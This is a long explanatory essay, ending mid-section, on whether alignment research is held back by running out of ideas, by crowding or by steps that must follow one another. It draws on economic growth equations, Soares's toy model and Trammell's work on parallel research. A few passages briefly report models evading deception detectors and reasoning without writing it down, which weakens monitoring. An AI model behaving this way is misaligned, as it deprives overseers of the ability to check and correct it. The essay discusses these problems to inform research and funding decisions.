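# Is Alignment Research Limited by a Shortage of Ideas or by Calendar Time?

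## Why more researchers may not mean faster progress

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when those systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Governments, AI companies and philanthropists are paying for more of it. But when a research field gains money and people, its output usually rises by a smaller percentage than its budget. Economists have two main explanations. The field may be using up its good ideas, or it may have too many people working at once. How much the new funding speeds up alignment research depends on how far each explanation applies.

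Suppose a field's budget rises tenfold in a year and its staff grows from 100 researchers to 1,000, but its output only doubles, from 50 useful results a year to 100. The 900 new researchers have added 50 results, or one for every 18 people.

That figure is compatible with both explanations. The newcomers may have worked through the remaining good problems by the spring and spent the rest of the year on hard ones, or they may have repeated one another's experiments, queued for equipment and taken up the senior staff's time with questions. Either way, the year ends with 100 results. The same difficulty arises for whole economies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could accelerate technology, notes that the losses from working in parallel are hard to separate from the diminishing returns of technological progress.

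The two explanations imply different output five years later if the same 1,000 people stay in their jobs. If the good ideas ran low, each person would still produce about one result a decade, and probably fewer, because five more years of results would have made the remaining ones harder to get. If the problem was congestion, and the newcomers have since learned the field, built equipment and divided up the work, the same people might together produce 200 or 300 results a year. In that case, the first year would have yielded little research for the effort but fairly good training.

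### What counts as progress in alignment

The field's daily work is fairly concrete. According to *Alignment*, the web page of the AI company Anthropic's alignment team, some of its researchers develop methods and datasets for training the company's model, Claude, to be helpful, harmless and honest. Others test whether the good behaviour holds up across a broad range of circumstances and work on the safety structures around the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helps back a fund of over £27 million for such research because it considers today's methods of training and controlling AI likely to be insufficient for future systems.

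Results are much harder to count in alignment research than in the invented field above. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Both judgements can be right, because a technique may improve the behaviour of today's assistants every year without bringing anyone closer to a method that works on systems their overseers can't understand. The second part of the definition of alignment research concerns those systems.

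Researchers also change their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes such a change at Google DeepMind in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks and towards solving particular safety problems directly, with experiments to show whether the work is succeeding. A result that counted for a lot under the old goal may count for little under the new one, so the team's measured productivity could change even if its people worked as hard and as well as before.

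The measurements are also flawed. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting it held in South Korea that July with nearly 200 people, lists several faults: detectors that a model learns to evade, tests that use a fraction of the computing power a model has in real use, and benchmarks whose expert graders know less than the models they grade. Because of such faults, when output appears to double, the true gain might be much larger, or there might be none.

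### Why there may be a deadline

Alignment research may have to succeed before AI companies build systems that people can no longer check or correct, whereas most sciences can recover from a decade of slow progress.

For a long time that point seemed distant. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, planned on 25 to 35 years, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance by 2040. In a November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. By superintelligence he means AI much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He also thinks no single current approach to alignment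 has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI systems to be improving their own successors within a few years, according to a paraphrase in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz 2026).

These are forecasts, and Christiano's own gives a two-in-three chance that the year passes without superintelligence. There is more direct evidence that oversight is slipping. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) illustrated how fast capabilities are improving with a task in which Claude had to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned the senators that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

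One reason more researchers may not mean faster progress is that overseers rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and the newest models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports this of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. In response, Lindsey's team at Anthropic has already shifted from pursuing a complete account of how networks function to favouring projects likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

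The deadline therefore comes when AI systems become too capable for their overseers to check, and it has no fixed date. Slower development or better oversight would push it back.

### Depletion, crowding, recovery and serial steps

*Idea depletion* means that each advance makes the next one harder, whatever the pace of work. Economists call it "fishing out" because anglers catch the easiest fish first, and each later fish takes longer to land. If nothing restocks the pond, the difficulty depends on how many fish have been caught, whether that took a week or a summer. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports that keeping up the customary doubling of transistors on computer chips takes 18 times the research input that it took in 1971. Some discoveries make later ones easier, so a field suffers from depletion only when this help is too small to make up for the loss of the easy problems.

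*Crowding* means that researchers working at the same time duplicate or obstruct one another's work, so adding researchers increases that year's progress less than proportionally. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Ten cooks in a kitchen built for two might make dinner faster than two cooks would, but not nearly five times faster, because they would wait for the stove and repeat each other's work. The problem is worse in research, for a reason Trammell (2026) gives in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two kitchens that cook the same dish can feed twice as many people, but a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up a field only to the extent that someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people do them simultaneously and combine the results.

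*Recovery* is the return of research productivity in a later period. After a few months in the kitchen, the same ten cooks know where everything is, the owner has installed more stoves, and someone has drawn up a rota, so they turn out far more dinners. Without the extra stoves and the rota, the kitchen would still be as crowded as before. A research field that kept its 1,000 people and changed nothing else would stay crowded too. Recovery needs a cause, such as the spread of results, the training of newcomers, or new tools and models. Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets many researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Anyone who expects today's low returns to improve should be able to say what will improve them, and roughly when.

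A *serial step* is a piece of research that cannot begin until another ends. Ord's example is a skyscraper, where more builders may finish a given storey sooner but cannot start it until the one below is done. Trammell imagines a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. They could not do it in ten minutes with any number of today's engineers, because people must find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers run many of those tests at the same time, so better tools can turn some serial work into parallel work.

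Serial steps limit progress more strictly than crowding does. Adding a researcher to a crowded field still helps a little, but a chain of serial steps takes a minimum amount of calendar time, however many people work on it. Some alignment researchers believe the hardest part of their field is such a chain. Ord, who raised the possibility in 2014, was less sure of it than of anything else in his essay, because the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most.

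A field can have all of these problems at once. Economists treat depletion and crowding as separate quantities in a single equation so that they can describe a field with a lot of one and little of the other.

### Time passing and work getting done

People often say that alignment needs more time. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that making AI safe takes time, and that handing the research over to AI systems would not change that, because they too could run out of it. But "time" can mean a year on the calendar or a year of work, and the two have different effects.

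If alignment research consists of serial steps, more calendar time helps only while people or AI systems are working through them. Some steps also involve unavoidable waiting, such as the weeks it takes for a long training run to finish.

A field can gain some benefits just by waiting. Ord argued that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early work may address the wrong problem or take the wrong approach to the right one. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools. But someone still has to make those tools. In alignment, the most useful new object of study is often a more capable model. When an AI company builds one, it might restore alignment researchers' productivity, but it also brings their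 deadline closer.

This complicates the choice between funding alignment work and funding efforts to slow AI down, which Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* until their positions had largely converged. Research funding pays for more work, while a slowdown gives researchers more calendar time, whose value depends on what they can do with it. An extra year could allow a serial step that no amount of hiring would have allowed. If depletion is the only obstacle, the extra year adds only the work that existing staff do in it, and a funder could have had that work earlier by hiring more people. If recovery depends on studying more advanced models, halting their development would delay the recovery too.

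### Three decisions that depend on the answer

Funders have to decide how fast to spend, and the question is pressing because they may soon have much more money. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged shares worth about $112 billion at the company's listing price, though for many causes besides AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of safety grants to such listings. Under pure depletion, an advance takes the same amount of work this year as in five years, so a deadline is a reason to spend at once. Crowding favours a steadier pace, with the early money going to training and tools. Ord thought that an hour spent early on building up a movement could well yield a hundred hours of labour later, though he warned that growing too fast might change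 a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Early investments also don't help if they take five years to produce results and the deadline is in two.

How many teams research managers should run in parallel depends on what is slowing progress. If the main problem is depletion, more teams get through the available ideas sooner, which is useful when time is short. In a crowded field, a tenth team may largely repeat the work of the other nine unless someone coordinates them. When steps must be done in order, extra teams cannot begin the next step early, but they can try different approaches to the current one, and everyone can move on when one team succeeds.

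The hope behind current plans, as Christiano describes it, is that AI systems will work out how to align their successors. There would be many of these AI researchers, and a large enough workforce can keep producing ideas even as they become harder to find. The effect of crowding is less predictable. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. But they also tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Someone must also check their work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating automated research because many profitable uses of AI depend on it, but he worries that solutions to the evaluation problem could come after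 too much of the time for alignment has passed.

When research steps must be done one after another, progress depends on how quickly AI researchers can finish each step. They may think and write code much faster than people do, but their experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones to finish. Running more copies of the researcher would not shorten that wait, though faster chips would.

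## Two models of diminishing returns and how to tell them apart

Economists usually put depletion and crowding into an equation that Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, published in 1995. It gives the growth rate of a field's knowledge:

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the field's level of knowledge or technology. For Jones, A was the productivity of a whole economy, meaning how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Other economists have since applied the equation to computer hardware, farming and medicine. S is the amount of research under way at a given moment, usually measured by the number of researchers. θ is a constant that covers everything else affecting the speed of research, such as the quality of tools.

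The *crowding exponent* is λ. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The *depletion exponent* is β. If β = 0, a constant number of researchers keeps A growing at the same percentage rate indefinitely. If β = 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, and if β = 2, it falls to a quarter with each doubling.

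Jones was correcting a 1990 model by Paul Romer, which assumed that a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. This amounts to setting λ at 1 and β at 0. Romer chose the formula partly because it was easy to work with, according to *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of these models. But if it were right, five times as many researchers should produce five times the growth. The number of scientists and engineers in American research rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, while the growth of income per person rose nowhere near fivefold.

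Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, attribute crowding to duplicated research, which can be accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when companies race to be first with a more powerful computer chip. In their model, each company's results rise in proportion to its own spending, so no company has a reason to hold back, even though the extra duplication lowers the average return on research spending for everyone.

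The depletion exponent β already accounts for the help that earlier discoveries give later researchers. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more new knowledge as the field advances, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant. Each researcher adds less in absolute terms only when β is above 1.

### From the pace of research to total progress

The equation describes the pace at one moment. To find the total over several years, multiply both sides by A^β, which leaves only θ · S^λ on the right. The growth rate of A is its rate of change divided by A, so the left side becomes A^(β−1) times the rate of change of A. By the chain rule of calculus, that is the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, then add up both sides over time, which gives:

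A^β at the end − A^β at the start = β · θ · (sum over time of S^λ)

Staffing affects progress only through the sum on the right. If λ is 1, that sum is the total number of researcher-years, and how a funder spreads them over time makes no difference. If λ is below 1, the same number of researcher-years produces more progress when fewer people work over a longer period.

Suppose a funder can pay for 1,000 researcher-years and must choose between 100 researchers for ten years and 1,000 researchers for one year. If λ is 1, the two schedules tie, because 10 × 100 and 1 × 1,000 both equal 1,000. If λ is 0.5, each year counts as the square root of its headcount, so the ten-year schedule totals 10 × 10 = 100 and the one-year schedule totals about 32. To reach 100 in a single year, the funder would need 10,000 researchers.

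| Crowding exponent (λ) | Progress from 1,000 people in one year, as a share of progress from 100 people in ten years | People needed to match the slow schedule in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 56% | about 2,150 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10,000 |

If λ is 0.5, doing ten years' work in one year therefore takes ten times as much total labour, though a funder with a deadline might still pay for it.

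The table measures progress by the rise in A^β. The gap in A itself can be smaller, because when depletion is heavy the slow schedule spends its extra effort on harder problems. If β is 3 and the field starts from almost nothing, the surge reaches about 68% of the slow schedule's level of A, even with λ at 0.5.

The order of the years doesn't matter in this equation, so one crowded year and nine quiet ones produce the same total whether the crowded year comes first or last. Productivity also doesn't recover in this equation if the field keeps its 1,000 people. If they later become more productive through training, better tools, or the other reasons given earlier, then θ or λ must have risen, but the standard equation holds both constant.

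### Why steady growth hides the difference

Suppose a field's staff grows by 20% a year and its knowledge by 10% a year, for decades. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β, so λ times 20% must equal β times 10%. Any exponents with β twice λ satisfy this. The field might have no crowding and substantial depletion (λ = 1, β = 2), or severe crowding and mild depletion (λ = 0.25, β = 0.5). The graphs of staff and knowledge would look the same in both cases.

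But if a funder then increased the staff tenfold overnight, research would go ten times as fast with λ at 1 and only 1.8 times as fast with λ at 0.25.

Economists call this an identification problem because the data identify the ratio λ/β but neither exponent separately. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate of 3.1 for β in the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, which assumes no crowding (λ = 1). If λ is 0.75 instead, the same data give a β of 2.4. The ratio only changes from 0.32 to 0.31, but in the second case part of the diminishing returns comes from too many researchers working at once rather than from a shortage of ideas.

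The ratio is enough for some questions. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether AI systems doing AI research would make faster and faster progress on a fixed stock of computer chips. In the standard model, that depends on whether software improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months and thinks this probably outpaces the growth in effort. But a funder who wants results before a deadline needs λ itself, because λ determines how much a larger staff would speed up research this year.

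More data would help only if growth were uneven, because measurements taken during steady growth repeat the same information. The equation has three unknowns, θ, λ and β, and each pair of consecutive measurements of A supplies one equation linking them. Erdil and colleagues therefore conclude that an economist needs at least four measurements of A, or more if they contain random error, and a record of staffing between them.

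The data can be weaker still. Erdil and colleagues found that often no available measure of research effort fits the record significantly better than setting λ to 0, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress. Almost nobody believes that, and a more likely explanation is that the measures are poor, partly because researchers can't agree on whom to count. In computer chess, S could be the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. A narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and the faster the count grows, the lower the estimated returns to research. Alignment has the same difficulty, since someone who makes an AI company's model follow instructions more reliably may not belong to a team with "alignment" in its name.

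### Observations that would separate them

A sudden change in staff is the most useful event for telling the two models apart, because S can jump in a week while A barely moves. The immediate change in pace therefore reflects λ and almost nothing else. If a field's pace triples when its staff triples, the field isn't crowded, even if it has few ideas left.

The pace after the surge ends provides a second test. Suppose a field began from almost nothing ten years ago and has had 100 researchers ever since. It grows to 1,000 for one year, then shrinks back to 100.

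If depletion is the only problem, growth jumps to ten times its old rate on the first day. By the end of the year, the field has doubled its total from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000, and growth has fallen to five times the old rate. When the extra people leave, growth with the remaining 100 is half what it was before the surge. The field hasn't lost anything, since it would have reached the same point after ten years at the old staffing.

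If crowding is the only problem and λ is 0.5, growth rises to 3.2 times its old rate, stays there all year, and returns to exactly the old rate when the extra people leave. The two cases differ from the first day, so an observer could tell them apart before the surge ends, though later figures would help confirm the answer.

Real surges are harder to interpret. New researchers take time to train, so a weak response in the first year may reflect inexperience rather than crowding, and funding may grow much faster than the number of useful researchers. Erdil and colleagues warn that when spending on a field is already large, doubling it may push up prices instead of doubling the research. Newcomers may also be less able than existing researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that falling average ability accounts for about half of what looks like crowding in the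 economy, because the most talented people go into research first. Copies of an AI model don't differ in ability, so λ could be closer to 1 for them than for people.

A slow pace after a surge is ambiguous too. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell pointed out that if a model includes only one cause of slower progress, economists will attribute the effects of every other cause to ideas getting harder to find. One such cause is research that mainly takes customers from a competitor. A company may spend billions to win a market a little sooner than its rival would have, and the economy gains very little from that work. In an alignment team, the other cause might be a change of management or a loss of access to the newest models.

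Counting duplicated work gives more direct evidence of crowding. An auditor could record how many teams ran substantially the same experiment in a given year. The count would miss other kinds of congestion, such as queues for computing power or for a supervisor's attention. It could also mislead in a depleted field, where several teams may converge on the same problem because few good ones remain. So the auditor would have to compare large and small groups at the same stage of research to see whether duplication grows with the number of people.

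AI agents make that comparison easier to arrange. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each population gets in a fixed period. This would show at what size the agents begin mostly to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. But larger populations will get further and run into harder improvements, so depletion would still have some effect on the results. Timing every population to the same milestone would avoid this, because in the standard equation the time a group needs to move between two given levels of knowledge is inversely proportional to S^λ, whatever the value of β.

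### The missing scale for alignment

The value of β also depends on how researchers choose to measure progress. Suppose one economist measures knowledge as A and another uses B, the square of A. B always grows at twice the rate of A. Substituting B into the research equation gives:

growth rate of B = 2θ · S^λ · B^(−β/2)

The depletion exponent has halved, and the crowding exponent, λ, is unchanged. An extreme scale, the exponential of A^β, removes depletion completely, so a constant staff produces constant growth forever. No choice of scale changes λ, because λ depends on how the pace of a large staff compares with that of a small one at the same level of knowledge, and a new scale multiplies both by the same factor.

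*Draft for comment* illustrates the problem with the example of a company that doubles both its sales force and its sales every year. Each salesperson still brings in $1 million, so a sales manager would say that productivity is constant. But if the manager divided the company's *growth rate* by the number of salespeople, as economists do for researchers, productivity would halve every year. Economists use this definition because they want to know whether an economy can keep growing exponentially without adding ever more researchers. Alignment researchers have no comparable reason to prefer either definition.

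Suppose a team of constant size works on a model that gives deceptive answers 16% of the time. The team cuts the rate to 8% in the first year, 4% in the second and 2% in the third. In percentage points, the yearly reductions are 8, 4 and 2, so the team seems to be running out of ideas fast. In halvings, the reduction is one a year, so progress isn't slowing at all. The number of honest answers for each deceptive one rises from about 5 to 12 to 24 to 49, so by that measure progress is accelerating.

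The purpose of the work sometimes determines how to measure progress. A company that pays compensation for each deceptive answer should count percentage points. But nobody knows how much reducing the rate of deceptive answers from 4% to 2% in today's model helps align systems that their overseers can't check.

Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponential growth in research effort eventually produces exponential growth in A. That is hard to do in a young field without long records of either. Even well-established scales can be unreliable. Erdil and colleagues report that one set of figures for China between 1978 and 2004 gives productivity growth of 3.6% a year and another gives roughly zero, largely because the two sets include different estimates of China's output in 1978.

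Progress in AI capabilities is also hard to measure. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model for conversation and adding an easy interface. It was obviously an advance, but nobody can say by what percentage. Forethought's calculations therefore rely on efficiency, the amount of computing power needed for a given performance, which is easier to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a version of the standard equation but gives efficiency and capability separate rates of return. In its model, efficiency gains increase the supply of automated research labour, while capability gains raise the limit on what that labour can accomplish.

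Alignment might need a similar division, with one measure for how reliable today's assistants are and another for how capable a system can be before its overseers can no longer check it. The field could be short of ideas for improving just one of them.

The claim that researchers are crowding each other is easier to test because it doesn't require a scale for measuring progress. An experiment could give a group of 10 researchers and a group of 40 the same model, with a 16% deception rate, and record how long each group takes to reduce the rate to 4%. If the larger group takes half as long, λ is 0.5 whether progress is measured in percentage points, halvings or any other unit, because both groups have made the same improvement. The experiment would still need a test of deception that the model can't evade, and its result might not apply to problems that are harder to divide among researchers.

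To test depletion, the experimenters would have to compare the effort needed to get from 16% to 8% with the effort needed to get from 8% to 4%, and decide whether the two steps are equal progress. If the second step takes longer, they can't tell whether ideas are running out or the second step was larger.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's model without depletion

Forecasts about automated research apply the equation far outside the historical record. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, to estimate technological progress in the decade after AI systems collectively match the world's human researchers. In their conservative scenario, total research effort grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. They estimate this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress at today's rate, despite crowding and depletion.

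They also consider a formula that gives a very different forecast:

g = θ · ln(S)

Here g is the growth rate of technology and ln is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side does not include A, so there is no depletion, and a constant staff would produce constant growth. But each doubling of research effort adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, rather than multiplying it by about 1.7 as in the standard equation when λ is 0.75.

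The reasoning, which they credit to Trammell, is that a fast-growing population of AI researchers would start with the tasks that are easiest to divide. The remaining tasks would be harder and harder to divide, until extra researchers had almost nothing useful to do and progress depended on experiments that have to be run one after another.

MacAskill and Moorhouse set the formula to match the standard equation for small changes today, so in both, 1% more research makes progress about 0.75% faster. After a ten-million-fold increase in research, the two give very different results. Under the formula, productivity growth would then be 19.6% a year, about 13 times the current 1.5%, and doubling research again would speed up progress by only 4%. A 13-fold speed-up is not far above the tenfold one they require for a century of progress in a decade, so they write that the case "no longer seems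 clear", especially once they put depletion back in.

The figure of 13 overstates the forecast, because growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If research effort rises fivefold each year, the formula gives an average of about seven times today's pace, or roughly 70 years of progress in ten. So a model with an unlimited supply of ideas predicts much slower progress than one in which ideas become steadily harder to find. With so many researchers, the assumption about how well they can work in parallel matters more than the one about depletion.

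The logarithmic formula can't be a full account of research either. With these settings, it gives zero growth at about a quarter of today's research effort and negative growth below that. If effort has grown by 4% a year, the world was at that level in the early 1990s, when technology was advancing. The formula is more useful as a warning about extrapolation, since many curves could match the standard equation near today's level of research but differ from it at much higher levels.

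A constant λ could also make forecasts too pessimistic. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell noted that people have become better at working together over time, through writing and later the internet, and that AI systems might improve at it much faster. He still considers Jones's equation useful for questions that don't extrapolate too far from it. A funder can reasonably use it to estimate what twice as many alignment researchers would achieve. To estimate what a million automated alignment researchers would achieve, the funder would first need to know how much of the work can be done in parallel.

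## Research steps that must follow one another

In the standard equation, a large enough staff can finish any amount of research by any date, unless λ is zero. That can't be true of a field whose hardest part is a series of steps that must be done in order, and some alignment researchers believe theirs is such a field.

### Soares's toy model

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a toy model to illustrate how some research must be done in sequence. In the model, aligning the first AGI, meaning an AI with roughly human-level general ability, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought a more realistic figure was 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The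 other 100 person-years form four pieces, each of which takes at least 25 years however many people are available.

Researchers can work on the four long pieces at the same time, so the project takes at least 25 years rather than 100. Forty ideal researchers could finish in that time, with four on the long pieces and 36 on everything else, and adding more would not make it any shorter.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. If some researchers bring AGI two years closer, only 24 years remain, and the long pieces will be unfinished when it arrives. Soares called such a loss a "death sentence", even if those researchers complete all 900 years of the divisible work. He aimed the argument at people in AI companies who accept that their work speeds up AI but think it helps alignment more.

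In a field that suffers only from crowding, a funder could make up for the two lost years with 8% more staff if λ is 1, 17% more if it is 0.5, and 38% more if it is 0.25. In Soares's model, no amount of extra staff could make up for them.

Computer engineers meet the same kind of limit when they split a program among many processors. If a share s of the program must run in sequence, then by Amdahl's law N processors speed it up by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/N). *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture* (Kale, 2019) gives the example of a program that is 99% divisible, which runs only about 50 times faster on 100 machines. No number of machines could make it more than 100 times faster.

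Soares's clearest example of alignment work that can be divided is studying how an AI behaves, since many people could make observations at the same time. Work that depends on having the right concepts is harder to divide. He thinks technical fields often build on subtly wrong concepts until a new generation knows the subject well enough to see the problem and is young enough to find another way of looking at it. His examples of slow conceptual work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. If alignment needs three rounds of such work, he argues, five years of work by a huge field would probably not be enough.

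### Researchers who do not "stack"

Soares also saw little sign that alignment researchers "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, anyone with the skill and vision to lead research set off in a new direction. He saw no synergy between the programmes of Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute. John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy had each added another direction without speeding up the others. He thought assistants and the occasional like-minded colleague could perhaps double a leader's speed. He had tried several ways of getting leaders to pursue one direction together, and all of them had failed.

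He pointed out that if every leader's approach took 30 years of study to succeed, recruiting more leaders would not produce a solution sooner than 30 years after the first leader started.

The evidence for this is thin. Soares named five people, and he chose them because each had a programme of their own. In his scheme, someone who joined an existing programme and made it much faster would count as support staff. The field was also very small. If one pair of researchers in 500 shares enough of an outlook to lead a project together, a group of ten, which has 45 possible pairs, has only about a 9% chance of containing a suitable one. A group of 1,000 would contain about 1,000 suitable pairs, though someone would have to introduce them.

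Other kinds of projects have this problem too. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the colleagues who train them, and everyone has more people to keep informed. Growing a team from five people to 50 raises the number of pairs of colleagues from 10 to 1,225. Nobody expects a million people to build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than a thousand people would. An experienced project manager would have predicted that quadrupling a team of alignment researchers wouldn't quarter the time.

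An obstacle common to both fields slows the companies building AGI as well as alignment research, and Soares's argument is about a race between the two. His argument holds only if AGI can come from divisible work, such as buying more chips and testing many small changes, while alignment has to wait for the long steps. If AGI also depended on a long chain of steps, a researcher who did only divisible work on capabilities wouldn't bring it any closer, and so wouldn't reduce the serial time left for alignment.

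Brooks's law is also better evidence that crowding slows a project than that the project needs a minimum amount of time. New staff eventually finish training, managers can reduce the number of links between people by splitting a project among small teams, and most late projects do get finished.

### Can anything shorten the long steps?

A discovery may have needed less time than it took. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915, but he spent more than two of those years on a version he later abandoned, and he needed Marcel Grossmann to point him to the right geometry. A tutor who already knew the mathematics might have saved him time, even if nobody could have shared the central insight.

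Alignment funders could try the same thing by giving their best theorists expert tutors, good managers and freedom from all other duties. Soares estimates that such help would double their speed. If his 25-year figure doesn't already assume that help, each long step would shrink to twelve and a half years, and losing two years out of 26 would be harmless.

New methods can remove the need to do steps in sequence. Until 2017, most leading language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time because each step depends on the result of the one before. Adding chips could do little to shorten that process within each text. The transformer, which replaced recurrent networks, lets chips process all the words of a training text at once. A new method might do the same for research steps, but a funder can't plan around one that hasn't been invented.

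Even if the long steps can't be shortened, researchers have to identify them before starting them. The toy model leaves one year to start all four, but real researchers don't have a list of them. They may need the results of many ordinary experiments to learn which theoretical questions matter, in which case some of the divisible work has to come before the long steps.

### One central problem or many small ones

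Some fields advance mainly through improvements that can be made independently. AI developers can work on better training data, network designs, training algorithms, code and hardware at the same time, and the gains usually multiply. Three 20% gains that multiply make a system about 73% better, regardless of which is finished first. If alignment were like this, it would have few long chains of steps, and adding researchers would help a lot.

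Those who side with Soares reply that such fields have already solved their central problem and have only small ones left. Deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, had to work before anyone could refine it. They expect alignment research to change its approach at least once before superintelligence, and that change to make many refinements of today's methods useless.

People often fail to notice when a central problem has been solved, which weakens this reply. Many AI researchers kept doubting deep learning long after it had begun to work, and alignment researchers could be making the same mistake about their own methods. Robotics doesn't fit either picture neatly. Gearboxes, motors and processors each held the field back for a time. Once each was good enough, engineers made small refinements to it, and something else became the obstacle.

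The disagreement is largely about whether alignment needs a new approach before AI systems take over the research. If today's methods can produce AI researchers that are somewhat more capable than people and have sound judgement, human researchers would only have to make many small improvements, and the AI systems could do the long steps. Sceptics think the handover requires solving the central problem first. An AI might produce alignment research that looks right and works on current models but fails on much more capable ones, and people would need a deep understanding of the subject to spot the flaw.

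### Many attempts at once

Soares's observation that researchers go in different directions also suggests a reply to him. Even if a field's leaders won't work together, funders can still support hundreds of them separately and wait for one to succeed.

The time saved by running attempts in parallel depends on how the chance of success is spread over time. Suppose each attempt has the same small chance of succeeding every month and takes 30 years to succeed on average. The chance that a single attempt has not succeeded after t years is e^(−t/30). For N independent attempts, the chance that none has succeeded is e^(−Nt/30), so the expected wait for the first success falls to 30/N years. That wait would average three years with ten attempts and less than four months with a hundred.

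Now suppose every attempt needs at least 20 years of study, after which success takes another ten on average. A single attempt still takes an average of 30 years to succeed. With ten attempts in parallel, the first success comes after an average of 21 years, and with a hundred, after 20.1, because the extra attempts shorten only the random part of the wait.

Approaches probably differ in length, as Soares acknowledged. If each is equally likely to take any time between 10 and 50 years, the average is again 30, but the fastest of three independent attempts takes 20 years on average and the fastest of nine takes 14. The field needs at least as long as the shortest workable approach takes, and that may be an approach nobody has tried. So the reply is strongest when people disagree widely about how to proceed, as Soares had observed they do.

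Many approaches may never work. If each has a 1% chance, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 300 give 95%. Someone then has to identify the three or so correct solutions among the 300. A proof checker could do this in mathematics, but alignment has no equivalent test for systems that don't exist yet.

Working independently is not always the best use of a budget either. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), AI agents that shared results and took specialised roles wrote code for AI chips, and it ran with 2 to 28% less delay than code by agents working separately. In *Gödel Forest* (2026), going from one agent to three raised the score on a standard programming test from 45% to 54%, but splitting a fixed budget among too many agents leaves each one unable to pursue its ideas very far.

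### Trammell's cap on parallel research

Economic models normally leave out the possibility of a minimum time. Trammell added it in July 2026 in a paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, and a shorter report for Epoch AI. In his model, effective research is limited by either the researchers and their equipment or the parallelization technology that lets them work together, whichever is scarcer. This replaces S in the standard equation with the smaller of S and P, where P is the largest amount of research that current tools can put to use at once. Additional researchers speed up progress in the usual way up to P, but beyond it they add nothing until someone improves the tools.

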